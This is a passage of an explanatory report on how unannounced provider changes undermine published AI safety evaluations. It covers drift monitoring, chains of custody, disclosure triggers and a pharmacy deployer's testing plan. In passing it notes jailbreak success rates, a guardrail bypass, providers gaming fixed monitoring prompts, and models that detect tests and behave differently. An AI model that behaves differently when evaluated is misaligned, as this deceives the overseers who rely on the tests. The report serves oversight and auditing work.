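Vasilyev's second run each day shows how much the ratings vary by chance. For the Claude models and Gemini, two identical requests a few minutes apart differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average. Requests on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev attributes this extra difference to shuffling the list of actions each day. News is an unlikely cause, since the actions were months or years old. A tester who compared only one day with the next might have mistaken the effect of the shuffling for drift.

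After that first step, the ratings drifted slowly, except where the service itself had changed. Vasilyev identified three such changes, which left little or no trace in the interface:

- On six days in September, Claude Sonnet 5 gave August 2026 as the date its knowledge ended, instead of January 2026, and its ratings changed on exactly those days.
- Mistral's chat interface changed in the middle of the month, and its ratings stayed different afterwards.
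- On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral ratings.

The first is the most persuasive, because two separate signs of a change appeared and disappeared together. Anthropic may have been sending some users to a different version, but Vasilyev had no way to check. He also points to an earlier study, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025), in which Cen and colleagues questioned twelve models almost daily and found both gradual drift and sudden shifts. Some of the sudden shifts coincided with known model updates, while others remained unexplained.

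### Changes that matter and changes that don't

Many of the changes these methods detect will have no effect on safety. In one of the 37 cases, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which probably reflects a superficial change to the software that converts text into tokens. A large shift in a model's output may not make the model better or worse at a task. When Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with differences in coding accuracy, the measure explained only about 39% of the variation (R² = 0.392). They did not compare the measure with refusals.

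Missed changes are a more serious problem for anyone who relies on guardrails. A provider can retrain a safety classifier without changing any of the model's probabilities. When Anthropic did this for Fable 5 in August, a monitor that sent "x" every hour would have missed the change, because both the old and new classifiers would have let that letter through. Such a monitor would also miss a router that diverts only distressed users. If it used the API, it would miss a new system prompt in a chatbot too.

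To detect changes like these, a tester has to send requests that the guardrail might block and count the refusals. Chen and colleagues did this with sensitive questions, and a deployer can do it with its own refusal tests. The mathematics of border inputs suggests that requests the guardrail blocks about half the time would be most useful. These should reveal a small shift in its threshold, while plainly harmless or plainly dangerous requests will probably get the same treatment as before. But sending borderline requests every hour could trigger the provider's misuse checks and get the tester's account suspended.

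Providers could also defeat the cheap monitors. They could recognise the one-letter prompt and keep sending it to the old model, although Chauvin and colleagues think the damage to a provider's reputation would outweigh the benefit if anyone found out. A provider can also make monitoring harder without meaning to. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there.

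None of these methods identifies the cause of a change. New weights, lower precision and a different graphics chip can all change the same log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues therefore recommend log-probability tracking as a cheap first check, with closer investigation if it detects a change. This is not enough for guardrails, because the tracking would never detect a retrained classifier. Refusal tests therefore have to run on their own schedule, even when the model appears unchanged.

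## Why do unannounced changes undermine published safety evaluations?

Two research teams test the same model from the invented provider Northgate, one in March and one in June. Each sends 200 harmful requests using the same jailbreak. The first team reports an attack success rate of 30% and the second reports 12%. Northgate may have improved its guardrails in the spring, as a reader of both papers will probably conclude, but the difference could have several other causes.

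### One model name, two results

Northgate may have learned of the jailbreak in April and trained a classifier to catch it. Both figures would then have been correct when measured, but the March figure would now be out of date. The June figure would also be a poor guide to other jailbreaks, since the classifier was trained on this one.

The name may instead be an alias that Northgate pointed to a new snapshot in May, and the new snapshot refuses more often. The old snapshot would then be as easy to jailbreak as before, and any customer who had pinned it would still face the 30% rate.

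Fallback can produce the same gap even if the provider changes nothing. Suppose a classifier sends 120 of the 200 requests to an older model, which refuses them all, and the named model gives harmful answers to 24 of the other 80. A team that excludes the 120 refusals because they came from a different model gets a harmful-answer rate of 24 out of 80, or 30%. A team that includes them gets 24 out of 200, or 12%.

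Using a different judge would also change the measured rate of harmful answers. Given the same 200 answers, a lenient judge might count 60 (30%) as harmful and a strict one only 24 (12%).

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 30% and 12% in tests of this size. If Northgate's true rate had stayed the same, two samples of 200 would differ this much only about once in 100,000 comparisons. Chance is a much more plausible explanation in small tests. Six successes in 20 requests and three in 25 also give 30% and 12%, but a gap that wide occurs about 15% of the time when the true rate hasn't changed.

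The teams can check some of this themselves by comparing how they treated fallback answers, exchanging judges and counting their requests. But only Northgate knows whether it retrained a classifier or moved the alias, and if the March system no longer exists, nobody can rerun the March test. Because a provider can change a system without announcing it, every comparison over time is open to doubt, even when the system stayed the same.

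Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), all at Microsoft, argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates often fail to support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer or which attack is stronger, because many of these conclusions rest on apples-to-oranges comparisons or measurements of low validity. Two teams could avoid most of these errors by agreeing on the requests and the judge, but they would still need the provider's help to know whether they had tested the same system.

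### From an evaluation to the served system

Readers can apply a published result to the current model only if they know exactly which snapshot, classifiers and system prompt the evaluators tested, and can confirm that the provider still serves that combination. To repeat the test, they need continued access to the snapshot and enough detail about the method.

Abraham and Bucknall call this connection a chain of custody, the legal term for the record of who has held a piece of evidence. They include the provider's content policy in it because readers also need to know which rules applied to the model when the evaluators tested it.

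Their August 2026 Silent Updates Scorecard measures how much of this chain outsiders can follow. It covers nine companies that develop models and serve them through their own APIs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The scorecard has 29 questions for these companies, on topics such as version names, change notes and safety evaluations, and four more for companies that host other firms' models. Answers had to come from public documents or ordinary API access. The researchers used archived copies from up to a year earlier where current pages were not enough.

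| Property | Providers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Identifiers include a version or date | 9 |
| Provider publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Provider compares the safety of successive versions | 6 |
| Documentation describes a snapshot that developers can pin | 5 |
| Provider lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Safety evaluation names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| Outsiders can match an API response to the evaluation of that snapshot | 0 |
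| Content policy applies to a particular version | 0 |
| Terms permit outside benchmarking | 3 |

Seven of these companies publish safety figures, some at great length, so the zeros do not mean that the companies neglect testing. But a reader with API access cannot confirm that the published figures were measured on the system the API now serves.

For example, the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5 gives detailed safety scores for two models, `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. But developers request snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and the card does not specify which snapshot produced the scores. If a developer found a much higher rate of harmful answers than the card reports, OpenAI could reply that the developer had tested a different version, and neither side could prove its case from public information.

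Anthropic came closest to fully linking its published evaluations to the model it released. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that evaluations used the final released snapshot, which developers can request by name. Abraham and Bucknall gave it only partial credit because some of the card's figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest results is sensible for judging how dangerous a model could become, but these figures do not describe the released model.

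Even if the model name in an evaluation fully matched the identifier in an API response, outsiders would have to trust the provider that both referred to the same system. The provider supplies the identifier, and none of the nine providers lets outsiders verify that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind it are the ones the evaluators tested.

One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies separately, so a second rater might have arrived at somewhat different totals. OpenAI has the most points, 23 out of 37, but Cohere has a slightly higher percentage because it has no comparable chatbot, so two questions do not apply to it. This difference is too small to mean much. The zeros in the table are more reliable because the researchers searched for counterexamples before recording each zero. The scores measure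 only disclosure, so a company with a low score may have excellent records that it does not publish.

### Terms that restrict testing

If providers do not publish the link, outsiders could try to reconstruct it by testing the models repeatedly. Six of the nine companies, all except DeepSeek, Meta and AI21, have terms that could hinder this. Cohere's terms prohibit using its service for benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict using their services to develop competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall argue that a company could stretch such a clause to cover benchmarking.

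At least one company has enforced such a clause. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under its ban on competing products, and news reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. The hosting company Together AI also prohibits benchmarking in its terms.

Researchers can still test models from these six companies. FAR.AI tested models from four of them in July 2026 and published the results. Unlike OpenAI, which competes directly with Anthropic, a university group that measures refusals is not building a rival product. The effect is probably on researchers who cannot risk a legal dispute or the loss of an account, and who may therefore choose a different subject.

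### Thirteen providers and four probes

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reviews the public documentation of 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. Its standard requires a versioned record of what the evaluators tested, a version identifier visible in the API, and a clear account of which changes lead to a new evaluation or limit the old one. None of the 13 providers meets the full standard.

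The paper also reports four small tests, or probes, of ways in which behaviour can differ from what an evaluation would suggest:

- Some answers steer the user towards something safer without refusing. An evaluation that counts only refusals would overlook this guardrail.
- DeepSeek V3 behaved differently at different endpoints, although the model had the same name.
- A single deployment behaved differently depending on the language of the request.
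- Repeated requests over 30 days, with settings meant to remove randomness, tested whether behaviour changed over time.

These probes show that such differences occur, but not how common they are. The differences also add to the problem in the example of the two teams. If the March team had tested in English through one host and the June team in Portuguese through another, their results could have differed even on the same day. The paper stresses that outsiders cannot trace such differences to a cause when nothing public ties the service to an evaluated version. A model that refuses in English and complies in Portuguese might have had too little safety training in Portuguese, or the provider's classifier might not read Portuguese well. The first fault would be in the model wherever it is hosted, while the second would be only in that provider's service.

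### A pinned snapshot, one year later

A missing link would matter less if served systems seldom changed. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether one pinned OpenAI snapshot, `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`, had changed. On 14 September 2025 and again exactly a year later, Facchini asked it 5,400 times whether to invest in a startup and how much. Within each year's set of prompts, only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied, and the two sets were byte-identical.

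The purpose was to measure bias. In 2025, founders who had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua received more money than founders from less prestigious universities. The average amounts differed by 0.47 standard deviations, which fell to 0.37 a year later. By then, an advantage of 0.30 standard deviations for founders with French names over those with White American names had disappeared.

There is good evidence that the nine effects Facchini measured shifted as a group (p = 0.005), but much weaker evidence about which ones did. No single effect had clearly changed once the analysis allowed for nine comparisons and the small number of names. Ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the overall shift, because a third test five weeks after the second found no detectable change. Facchini did not record which model identifier the API returned in 2025, so the claim that both tests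 reached the same snapshot relies partly on the saved code.

Claude Fable 5.1 changed more clearly in those five weeks. Its preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 under the same model name, and the difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But Facchini tested the model only once on each occasion. Part of the October test also ran several times faster than the rest, which suggests that Anthropic's servers did not handle all the requests in the same way.

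According to OpenAI's documentation, the company changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter the output of an unchanged model. Such a change could explain the GPT-4.1 result, but no public document records one between the two tests.

The study measured bias in investment decisions, which is not a guardrail, and a model can become more or less biased without refusing more requests. The study is still relevant because it followed careful evaluation practice, including pinning a dated snapshot, and its result did not hold for a year. New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software as evidence for up to a year.

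After a year, most of the original audit could also no longer be repeated. Google and Mistral had retired two of the four models Facchini tested in 2025, and Together AI no longer offered a third, from DeepSeek, through the service Facchini had used. OpenAI still offered the fourth, GPT-4.1, but announced in October 2026 that it would shut it down in January. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice. OpenAI's general policy for such models is six months, with exceptions for safety and compliance, and Mistral's policy was also six. Without the old snapshot, a researcher who gets a different result cannot determine whether the model changed or the first test was wrong.

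### Scores that do not carry over to the next version

When a provider points an alias to a different model version, users who rely on an old evaluation are in effect applying one version's score to another. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how large an error this can cause. The study tested three successive generations of each of four open-weight model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). All twelve models took the same five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Each test had 200 questions, and each question came in three wordings.

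For each test, the change from one generation to the next is:

change = 100 × (new score − old score)

The average size of these changes, whether up or down, was 8.00 percentage points. In a simulation where each model family's underlying ability stayed the same and scores varied only because of sampling, the average was 2.22 points. The observed changes were about 3.6 times as large as this simple model of chance would predict.

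In 47.5% of cases, the newer version scored lower. On a simplified version of XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses the right requests, Yi rose from 51.6% to 65.2% and then 74.7%, while Qwen fell from 74.2% to 65.5% and then 63.7%. A company that chose Qwen for its first score and later upgraded would have been wrong to assume that the score still applied.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge limits to how far these findings extend. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, which is small, and the researchers ran them at reduced precision. Four of the five tests were nonstandard versions. The audit did not cover closed services such as Claude or ChatGPT, and its 40 changes are not independent of each other, because each middle generation appears in two comparisons. The audit best supports the modest claim that people should not assume a safety score still holds after a change of version,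 even within one model family.

A new version can also move a problem to an outcome that the old test does not measure. The DeepSeek model that Facchini tested in 2025 funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave the elite founders it funded about €30,000 more. Its 2026 successor gave them only about €9,000 more but funded them 33 percentage points more often. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have seen an improvement and missed the wider gap in funding rates.

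Guardrails can fail similarly when a provider changes another part of the system. Some safety classifiers read a model's internal representation of a text rather than the text itself, and developers train them on one version of the model. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated small shifts in these representations, like those an update might cause. A shift of about one degree reduced a classifier's detection score from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell by only 14%, and 72% of its mistakes came with high confidence, so a provider that monitored only confidence might not notice the failure. The shifts were artificial, and a careful provider would retrain such a classifier along with the model. Still, the experiment is a good reason to retest the whole served system after a change to any part of it, because a classifier's earlier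 evaluation may no longer apply even if the classifier itself hasn't changed.

### Disclosure triggers

Laws and company policies often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either word. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing these words with three kinds of trigger, each with its own consequence:

| Trigger | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Refusals on a fixed safety test change significantly, or a new dangerous ability appears | Full re-evaluation |
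| Drift | Answers to a large set of fixed prompts shift beyond a set threshold | Updated documentation |
| Component | The provider changes a system prompt, classifier, router or tool | A dated entry in a log within a fixed period |

The component trigger is the most useful one for guardrails because it does not depend on anyone measuring a change in behaviour. It would have required a log entry when Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August, whatever the effect, and the large drop in fallbacks might have activated the capability trigger too. Fan and colleagues recommend a new audit when a developer changes a model's weights, size, training recipe, or the software that formats and divides its text. Those criteria are enough for a model people download, but they would not cover a new classifier around a served model.

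A provider that knows the fixed prompts could game the thresholds by keeping its answers to those prompts steady while the rest of the system changes. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or having trusted outsiders keep some of them secret, but accept that neither would fully solve the problem. They also expect companies to resist, since the triggers would add costs, expose them to audits and limit their freedom to make unannounced changes. Makers of aircraft, medicines and medical devices already work under comparable rules, though the risks differ.

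In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin considers small changes to models and infrastructure acceptable as long as providers always disclose them, so that users can check whether their applications still work. Disclosing every change avoids arguments about which ones are large enough to report, but a large provider might publish so many entries that few people would read them. A log that software can read and filter would help.

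### Test files and fixed versions

Researchers can test for unannounced changes without waiting for providers. The position paper *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* argues that the conference should require a small "drift-audit" file with any paper whose main claims depend on a hosted model. The file would contain a few probes, such as requests the model should refuse, along with their expected results, a record of the model and settings, and a script that reruns the probes.

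If the March team had attached such a file, the June team could have run it before starting. If the model then refused 19 of 20 probes it used to answer, the June team would know that the system had changed and could warn readers against a direct comparison. If all the results matched, a large change would be less likely, though a classifier for a subject the probes didn't cover might still have changed. The file would not identify the cause in either case, so the position paper also recommends that providers supply machine-readable change logs.

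Fixed versions would allow a stronger check. A content hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file practically always changes the code. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by such a hash and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can record the hash and later request exactly the same deployment. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing comparable at any other company in their study, and take Replicate as proof that such versioning is feasible.

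This is convincing for open-weight models, which make up much of what such hosts serve. For a closed model, the hash would have to cover the classifiers, router and system prompt as well as the weights, and customers would have to trust the provider to calculate it honestly. A provider could hash each component separately, so outsiders would learn which part had changed without seeing its contents.

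Testers also need permission. Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. It would cover good-faith testing for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period. Similar protections exist for whistleblowers and in copyright law. A strict reading of the condition on commercial aims would exclude security companies such as Gray Swan, which do some of the most demanding tests.

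### What a perfect record would not fix

A complete chain of custody would establish which system the evaluators tested, but it wouldn't show whether they tested it well. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says that traditional evaluation results may not correlate well with how a model behaves in use. Evaluators often choose unusual prompts that are likely to cause failures, and models sometimes detect a test and behave differently. A 12% attack success rate could therefore predict real misuse poorly even if Northgate never changed the system.

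Even thorough testing before an update does not remove the need to test again afterwards. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, another ICML paper, argues from theory and experiments that tests of a model's visible answers cannot reliably determine whether it will remain aligned after an update. Two models that give the same answers today might respond very differently to the same further training.

Some future systems may have no fixed version for an evaluation to refer to. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a coding assistant that keeps learning from its users after release. A hash of its weights taken on Monday might not match one taken on Tuesday, even though nobody at the company had decided to update it. Evaluators would have to test how the assistant learns as well as what it does on a given day, and a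 log of deliberate changes would omit most of the changes that mattered.

### Repair against stability

People who rely on a published evaluation want the system to stay as it was, but Anthropic could have kept the evaluations it published with Fable 5 accurate only by leaving Amazon's bypass open. Although an outdated evaluation misleads its readers, providers should still fix a known jailbreak, because the jailbreak can harm people who have never used the model.

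It is harder to say whether providers should describe the repair. If Northgate announced that its classifier now looked for harmful requests disguised as exam questions, attackers would know to stop using that disguise. They might also infer that the classifier had been weak against it until then, and check other companies' models for the same weakness. A provider could use this argument to justify publishing nothing.

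A provider can publish a useful notice of a guardrail change without revealing the rule itself. Northgate could publish "12 April: cybersecurity classifier updated for all API customers" and keep the classifier's instructions, training examples and weak points secret. Anthropic has already gone further. Facchini notes that the company documented Fable 5's return on 1 July with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. Anthropic also disclosed what the filter was meant to catch. FAR.AI looked for a universal jailbreak later that month and did not find one. This shows that a provider can publish such a notice and keep a strong guardrail, but it is weak evidence that the notice did no harm, because FAR.AI did not design its attacks to exploit the notice.

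Attackers would gain little from knowing the date of a change in most cases. Someone whose jailbreak stops working already knows something has changed. Chauvin and colleagues showed that outsiders can cheaply find the approximate time of many changes to weights or infrastructure.

Announcing a change can sometimes help attackers. If Northgate repaired its own API on Monday and a cloud host installed the repair a week later, a notice on Monday would direct attackers to the host. Northgate could avoid this by delaying the notice until every host had the new classifier. A notice that a classifier has become more lenient also encourages attackers to retry old jailbreaks. Northgate could leave out the direction of the change, but ordinary users would soon see that the model was answering more of their questions.

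Even this short notice would be valuable to the two research teams. They would know that the 30% result predates a new cybersecurity classifier. If the log was complete and contained no entry for new weights, they could also rule out the moved alias as an explanation. They would still not know how much of the 18-point fall the classifier caused, and would have to say so in any comparison.

The weakest part of the proposal is ensuring that the log is complete. An outside monitor might notice if Northgate failed to log new weights, but the cheap monitors cannot detect a retrained classifier, so the entries that matter most for guardrails are the hardest for outsiders to check. An independent auditor with access to Northgate's internal records could compare them with the public log without publishing the rules or the training data.

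Dated notices also help less when changes are frequent. If a provider retrains its classifiers every two weeks, an evaluation might be out of date before it is finished. From the notices, readers would know that the guardrail had changed, but not whether it was now better or worse.

Southgate could reduce this problem by keeping its old classifiers. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a guardrail system in which engineers leave each released component unchanged and add new versions beside it. A central program sends each customer's requests to the right version. Engineers can release an urgent fix quickly and return to the earlier version at once if the fix causes trouble. They can also repair a guardrail without erasing the version that evaluators tested.

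Known jailbreaks would keep working if customers stayed on the old version, so Southgate should move everyone to the repaired one. It could still let approved testers use the March version in a closed environment. The June team could then send the same 200 requests to both versions on the same day, with the same judge, and measure how much the repair helped. Southgate would have to pay for the extra computing and tightly restrict access to the old version. Such testing has a precedent, since OpenAI has already let AISI test unreleased versions of its safeguards.

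## What can a deployer do about guardrails that may fail or change?

Few deployers will get the access to unreleased safeguards that OpenAI gave AISI. The rest must rely on what the API returns and on the parts of the product they control. Suppose a pharmacy chain builds a chat assistant on Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's API. Customers ask it about side effects, missed doses and drug interactions, and it drafts repeat-prescription requests for the pharmacists. Someone might jailbreak it, or it might stop answering ordinary questions after an unannounced change.

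### What to pin

The pharmacy should request the model by its snapshot identifier, because the provider can point an alias to a different snapshot at any time. OpenAI did this on 6 August 2026, when it moved its alias `chat-latest` to a new snapshot. OpenAI recommends a named model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for finished products.

The pharmacy should also keep numbered versions of its system prompt, its settings and the descriptions of any tools the model can use. Then it can rule out its own changes when the assistant behaves differently.

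The pharmacy also has to decide what happens after a classifier blocks a request. If it sets fallback to "default", Anthropic chooses the replacement model based on the category of the refusal, and can change that choice later. The pharmacy can instead name up to three permitted models, which the API tries in order. Naming the models is better here, because otherwise a customer's question about a toxic plant might go to a model the pharmacy has never tested.

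None of this fixes the provider's classifiers. Anthropic tells developers that if they notice unexpected differences on a stable model identifier, an infrastructure update is "the most likely cause". The pharmacy will need good records to recognise such a change.

### What to log

For every answer, the pharmacy should record:

- the date and time
- the model identifier it requested and the one the API returned
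- the versions of its system prompt and settings
- the reason the answer stopped and, after a refusal, the category
- every model that worked on the request

When Fable 5's classifiers refuse a request, the response has the status code for a successful request, so a monitor that only counts errors will miss the refusal. The response usually includes a category, such as "bio" for biology, and a written explanation. Anthropic warns that the explanation's wording can change, so the pharmacy's software should rely on the category. AWS documents the same fields for Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock, so the log could stay much the same if the pharmacy changed hosts.

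A sudden rise in "bio" refusals would suggest that a classifier had become stricter. It would also cost the deployer money, because Anthropic charges for biology refusals even when the model has written nothing. The charge is meant to deter large-scale attempts to get past Anthropic's safeguards.

The model identifier returned with a response can reveal changes that nothing else does. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of test cases through a coding tool, but Claude Opus 4.8 completed 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the identifier was the only sign of the switch. The switch affected some subjects more than others. Of the cases that a safety filter should block, Opus 4.8 judged 79% in one collection and 32% in another. Without the identifier, a tester could easily have mistaken a difference between models for a difference between subjects.

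Once a conversation has fallen back to another model, the API may send later messages straight to that model for about an hour. These responses lack the usual marker showing where one model took over from another, but each still includes the name of the model that produced it. This routing could distort a test that resends a conversation within the hour, so the pharmacy should run its main tests with fallback off and test the fallback models separately.

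OpenAI (2023) described a field called `system_fingerprint`, a code for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and configuration. A new fingerprint is a good reason to rerun the tests, but Microsoft cautions that responses can vary even when the fingerprint and the seed (a number meant to make the random choices repeatable) are the same.

Customers' questions contain health information, so the pharmacy should store these technical fields separately from the conversations. It can then delete the conversations early and still have a record of how the service changed.

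### Which actions the assistant may take

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for deciding how to deploy language models, separate writing text from having the authority to act. In their customer-support example, an assistant may draft an explanation of a refund but may not issue the refund without a separate check. For clinical assistants, they recommend a narrow scope, frequent abstention and referral to a clinician. The pharmacy could apply this as follows:

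| Task | What the assistant does | What the pharmacy's staff or other software does |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hours and stock | Answers | Supplies current data |
| Side effects and interactions | Answers from approved leaflets | A pharmacist takes unclear cases |
| Repeat prescription | Drafts the request | Software checks the record and a pharmacist approves |
| Change of dose | Passes the question on | The prescriber decides |
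| Possible overdose | Gives the emergency number at once | Software alerts a pharmacist |

The pharmacy should enforce these limits in ordinary software. A system prompt that says "never approve a prescription" is only an instruction to the model, and a jailbreak may defeat it. If the assistant's account has no permission to approve prescriptions, a jailbreak can produce bad advice but can't release any medicine.

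Abbas and colleagues estimate the cost of each request by adding up computing, retries, human review and the expected damage from failures. For harms that have no sensible price, such as a severe clinical error, they set a maximum probability instead. If the pharmacy allowed at most one severe dosing error in 100,000 answers, it would have to reject any change that raised the risk to one in 10,000, however much staff time the change saved.

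The pharmacy can hardly check such a limit. By the rule of three, it would need about 300,000 answers without a severe error to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000. Removing the assistant's ability to act is more dependable than trying to measure such a rare failure.

### Requests to refuse and requests to answer

Bad advice can still hurt someone, so the pharmacy also needs a regression test, a fixed set of requests that it sends repeatedly to check whether the assistant's behaviour has changed. The set should include requests the assistant must refuse, such as help forging a prescription, and requests it must answer, such as what to do after missing an antibiotic dose.

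The hardest requests to classify are probably the most useful. A parent whose child has swallowed some tablets may ask how many are dangerous, and so may someone planning to hurt another person. The pharmacists have to decide beforehand what a good answer is, which here might be urgent advice to call the emergency number, without any figures.

The pharmacy also needs a consistent way to judge the answers. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) compared two AI judges, which gave the same label to 89.1% of the answers they both assessed. For one model, 32% of requests changed outcome at least once across 20 runs according to the first judge, but 27.3% according to the second. If the pharmacy's judge is itself a hosted model, it can change too. Saving the old answers and having the current judge relabel a sample of them would reveal such a change.

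Companies often test software only before releasing a new version. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, recommend testing prompts continuously. They work for a consultancy, Thoughtworks, but the advice is sound for any model that can change between releases.

### Measuring drift

The simplest measure of change is the share of requests whose outcome differs between two runs. But some outcomes will differ by chance, so the pharmacy should run the test twice on each date and subtract the average same-day difference:

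drift = share that differ between dates − average share that differ on the same day

Suppose the test has 400 requests. Two runs on 1 June differ on 20 of them (5%), and two runs on 1 July differ on 28 (7%), an average of 6%. If a June run and a July run differ on 52 (13%), the drift is 13 − 6 = 7 percentage points.

The same-day difference can be large. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, five times each at the same settings. The outcome was not the same all five times for 5–12% of requests at temperature 0, where models should barely vary, and for about 12–24% at temperature 1. Some of this variation came from the judge, and two runs would disagree less often than five. The models were small and lacked a provider's classifiers, so the pharmacy has to measure its own baseline at the temperature it uses for customers.

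Subtracting chance makes the drift measure less sensitive to small changes, even when they affect many requests. If a request's probability of refusal moves from p to q, and runs are independent, its expected contribution to drift is (p − q)². A request that the model always refused and now never refuses contributes 1, while one whose refusal probability falls from 95% to 90% contributes 0.0025. If the refusal probability of all 400 requests fell this much, the expected drift would be 0.25 percentage points, although refusals had fallen by five points. The pharmacy should therefore also compare refusal rates, separately for each list.

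### How many requests to send

Suppose the pharmacy wants to detect a fall in refusals from 95% to 90% on the list of requests that the assistant must refuse. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size (80% power). If each run uses different, independent requests, the number per run is:

n = [1.96√(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84√(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

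Here a is 0.95, b is 0.90 and m is their average, 0.925, which gives about 435 requests per run. Smaller changes need many more requests. Detecting a fall from 95% to 93%, for example, would take about 2,200 per run.

Reusing the same requests can reduce this number. With fresh requests, one run may happen to contain more difficult ones, which adds noise to the comparison. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that when both runs use the same items, only those whose outcome changes affect the result. The uncertainty then depends on the share of items that change, f. To detect a fall of size d, the pharmacy needs roughly:

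N = 7.85 × f / d²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance. If 8% of outcomes change and refusals fall by five percentage points, N is about 250. If 14% change, the share to expect if the two runs' outcomes were unrelated, N is about 440 and reuse no longer has an advantage. Reuse therefore helps most when same-day variation is low.

The pharmacy counts the changes in each direction. Suppose that 16 of 250 requests went from refused to answered and 4 went the other way. If the refusal rate had not really changed, each of the 20 changes would be equally likely to go either way. There would be about a 0.6% chance of 16 or more going from refused to answered, so the guardrail has probably weakened.

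Kübler and colleagues, all at Amazon, developed this method to check whether cheaper ways of running a model reduce its accuracy, and detected losses as small as 0.3%. They did not study refusals, but the same mathematics applies to any outcome with two values. They also advise dropping items that are unlikely to change, since these lengthen the test without giving information about degradation. The pharmacy should follow this advice except for some plainly dangerous requests, which it should keep because even one answer to them would be serious.

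Results from reused requests strictly apply only to those requests. They could miss a change in how the model handles a new medicine, so the pharmacy should add new requests every few months and run them alongside the old ones. If the pharmacy tests weekly at 5% significance, it should expect two or three false alarms a year, so it should repeat a failed test before acting.

### Compatibility gates and their limit

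*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and colleagues, April 2026) proposes using such tests to decide whether to adopt an update. The deployer first writes a "production contract", which is an internal list of measurable requirements, not an agreement with the provider. The deployer then groups its tests by type of risk and runs each test several times. A compatibility gate compares each group's results with the requirements and blocks the update for review if any group fails.

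Grouping matters because an average can hide a failure. The pharmacy's assistant might get better at explaining side effects but worse at refusing to help with forged prescriptions. In a small trial with 25 programming prompts, Chishti and colleagues found that database and login code stayed fairly stable across Claude versions. Answers to tasks that required a strict data format drifted more, and one model wrote its answer in the wrong programming language.

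They set their thresholds by intuition and acknowledge that nobody yet has a principled way to choose them. Their example contract requires 100% compliance with a format. If the pharmacy required the same for 200 requests, an unchanged model that failed each one 1% of the time would pass the gate in only about 13% of runs (0.99²⁰⁰). A better rule would allow a few failures on ordinary questions and require a person to review any failure on the most dangerous ones.

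A gate works when the deployer controls when the update happens. The pharmacy could keep using Fable 5 while it tests Fable 5.1, and switch only if the new model passes. But it could not have held back the new biology classifier that Anthropic introduced in August, because customers would have started getting different answers as soon as it went live. For changes like that, the gate's tests can only detect the change afterward. Weekly tests might detect it up to a week late, or later if the change is small. Log-probability tracking could prompt an earlier test where the API supports it, but would miss a new classifier.

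The pharmacy therefore needs to decide beforehand how to respond to an alarm. Chishti and colleagues suggest changing the prompt or workflow, or switching to a fallback, and then testing again. If the assistant began to answer requests it should refuse, the pharmacy could restrict it that same day to questions about opening hours and stock. If it began to refuse harmless questions about one medicine, software could send those questions to a pharmacist.

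### Adding another filter

The pharmacy can also add its own filter. As with the provider's own layers, the benefit depends on whether the same requests get past both. If the provider's guardrails miss 5% of harmful requests and the pharmacy's filter misses 10%, then 0.5% get past both if the misses are independent, but 5% do if the filter misses everything the provider's guardrails miss.

For cases in between, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use this formula, where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses:

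combined miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For miss rates of 5% and 10%, ρ can be no higher than about 0.69. Yang measured correlations between real filters, and two of his median values give an idea of what the pharmacy might expect:

| Correlation between misses | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% |
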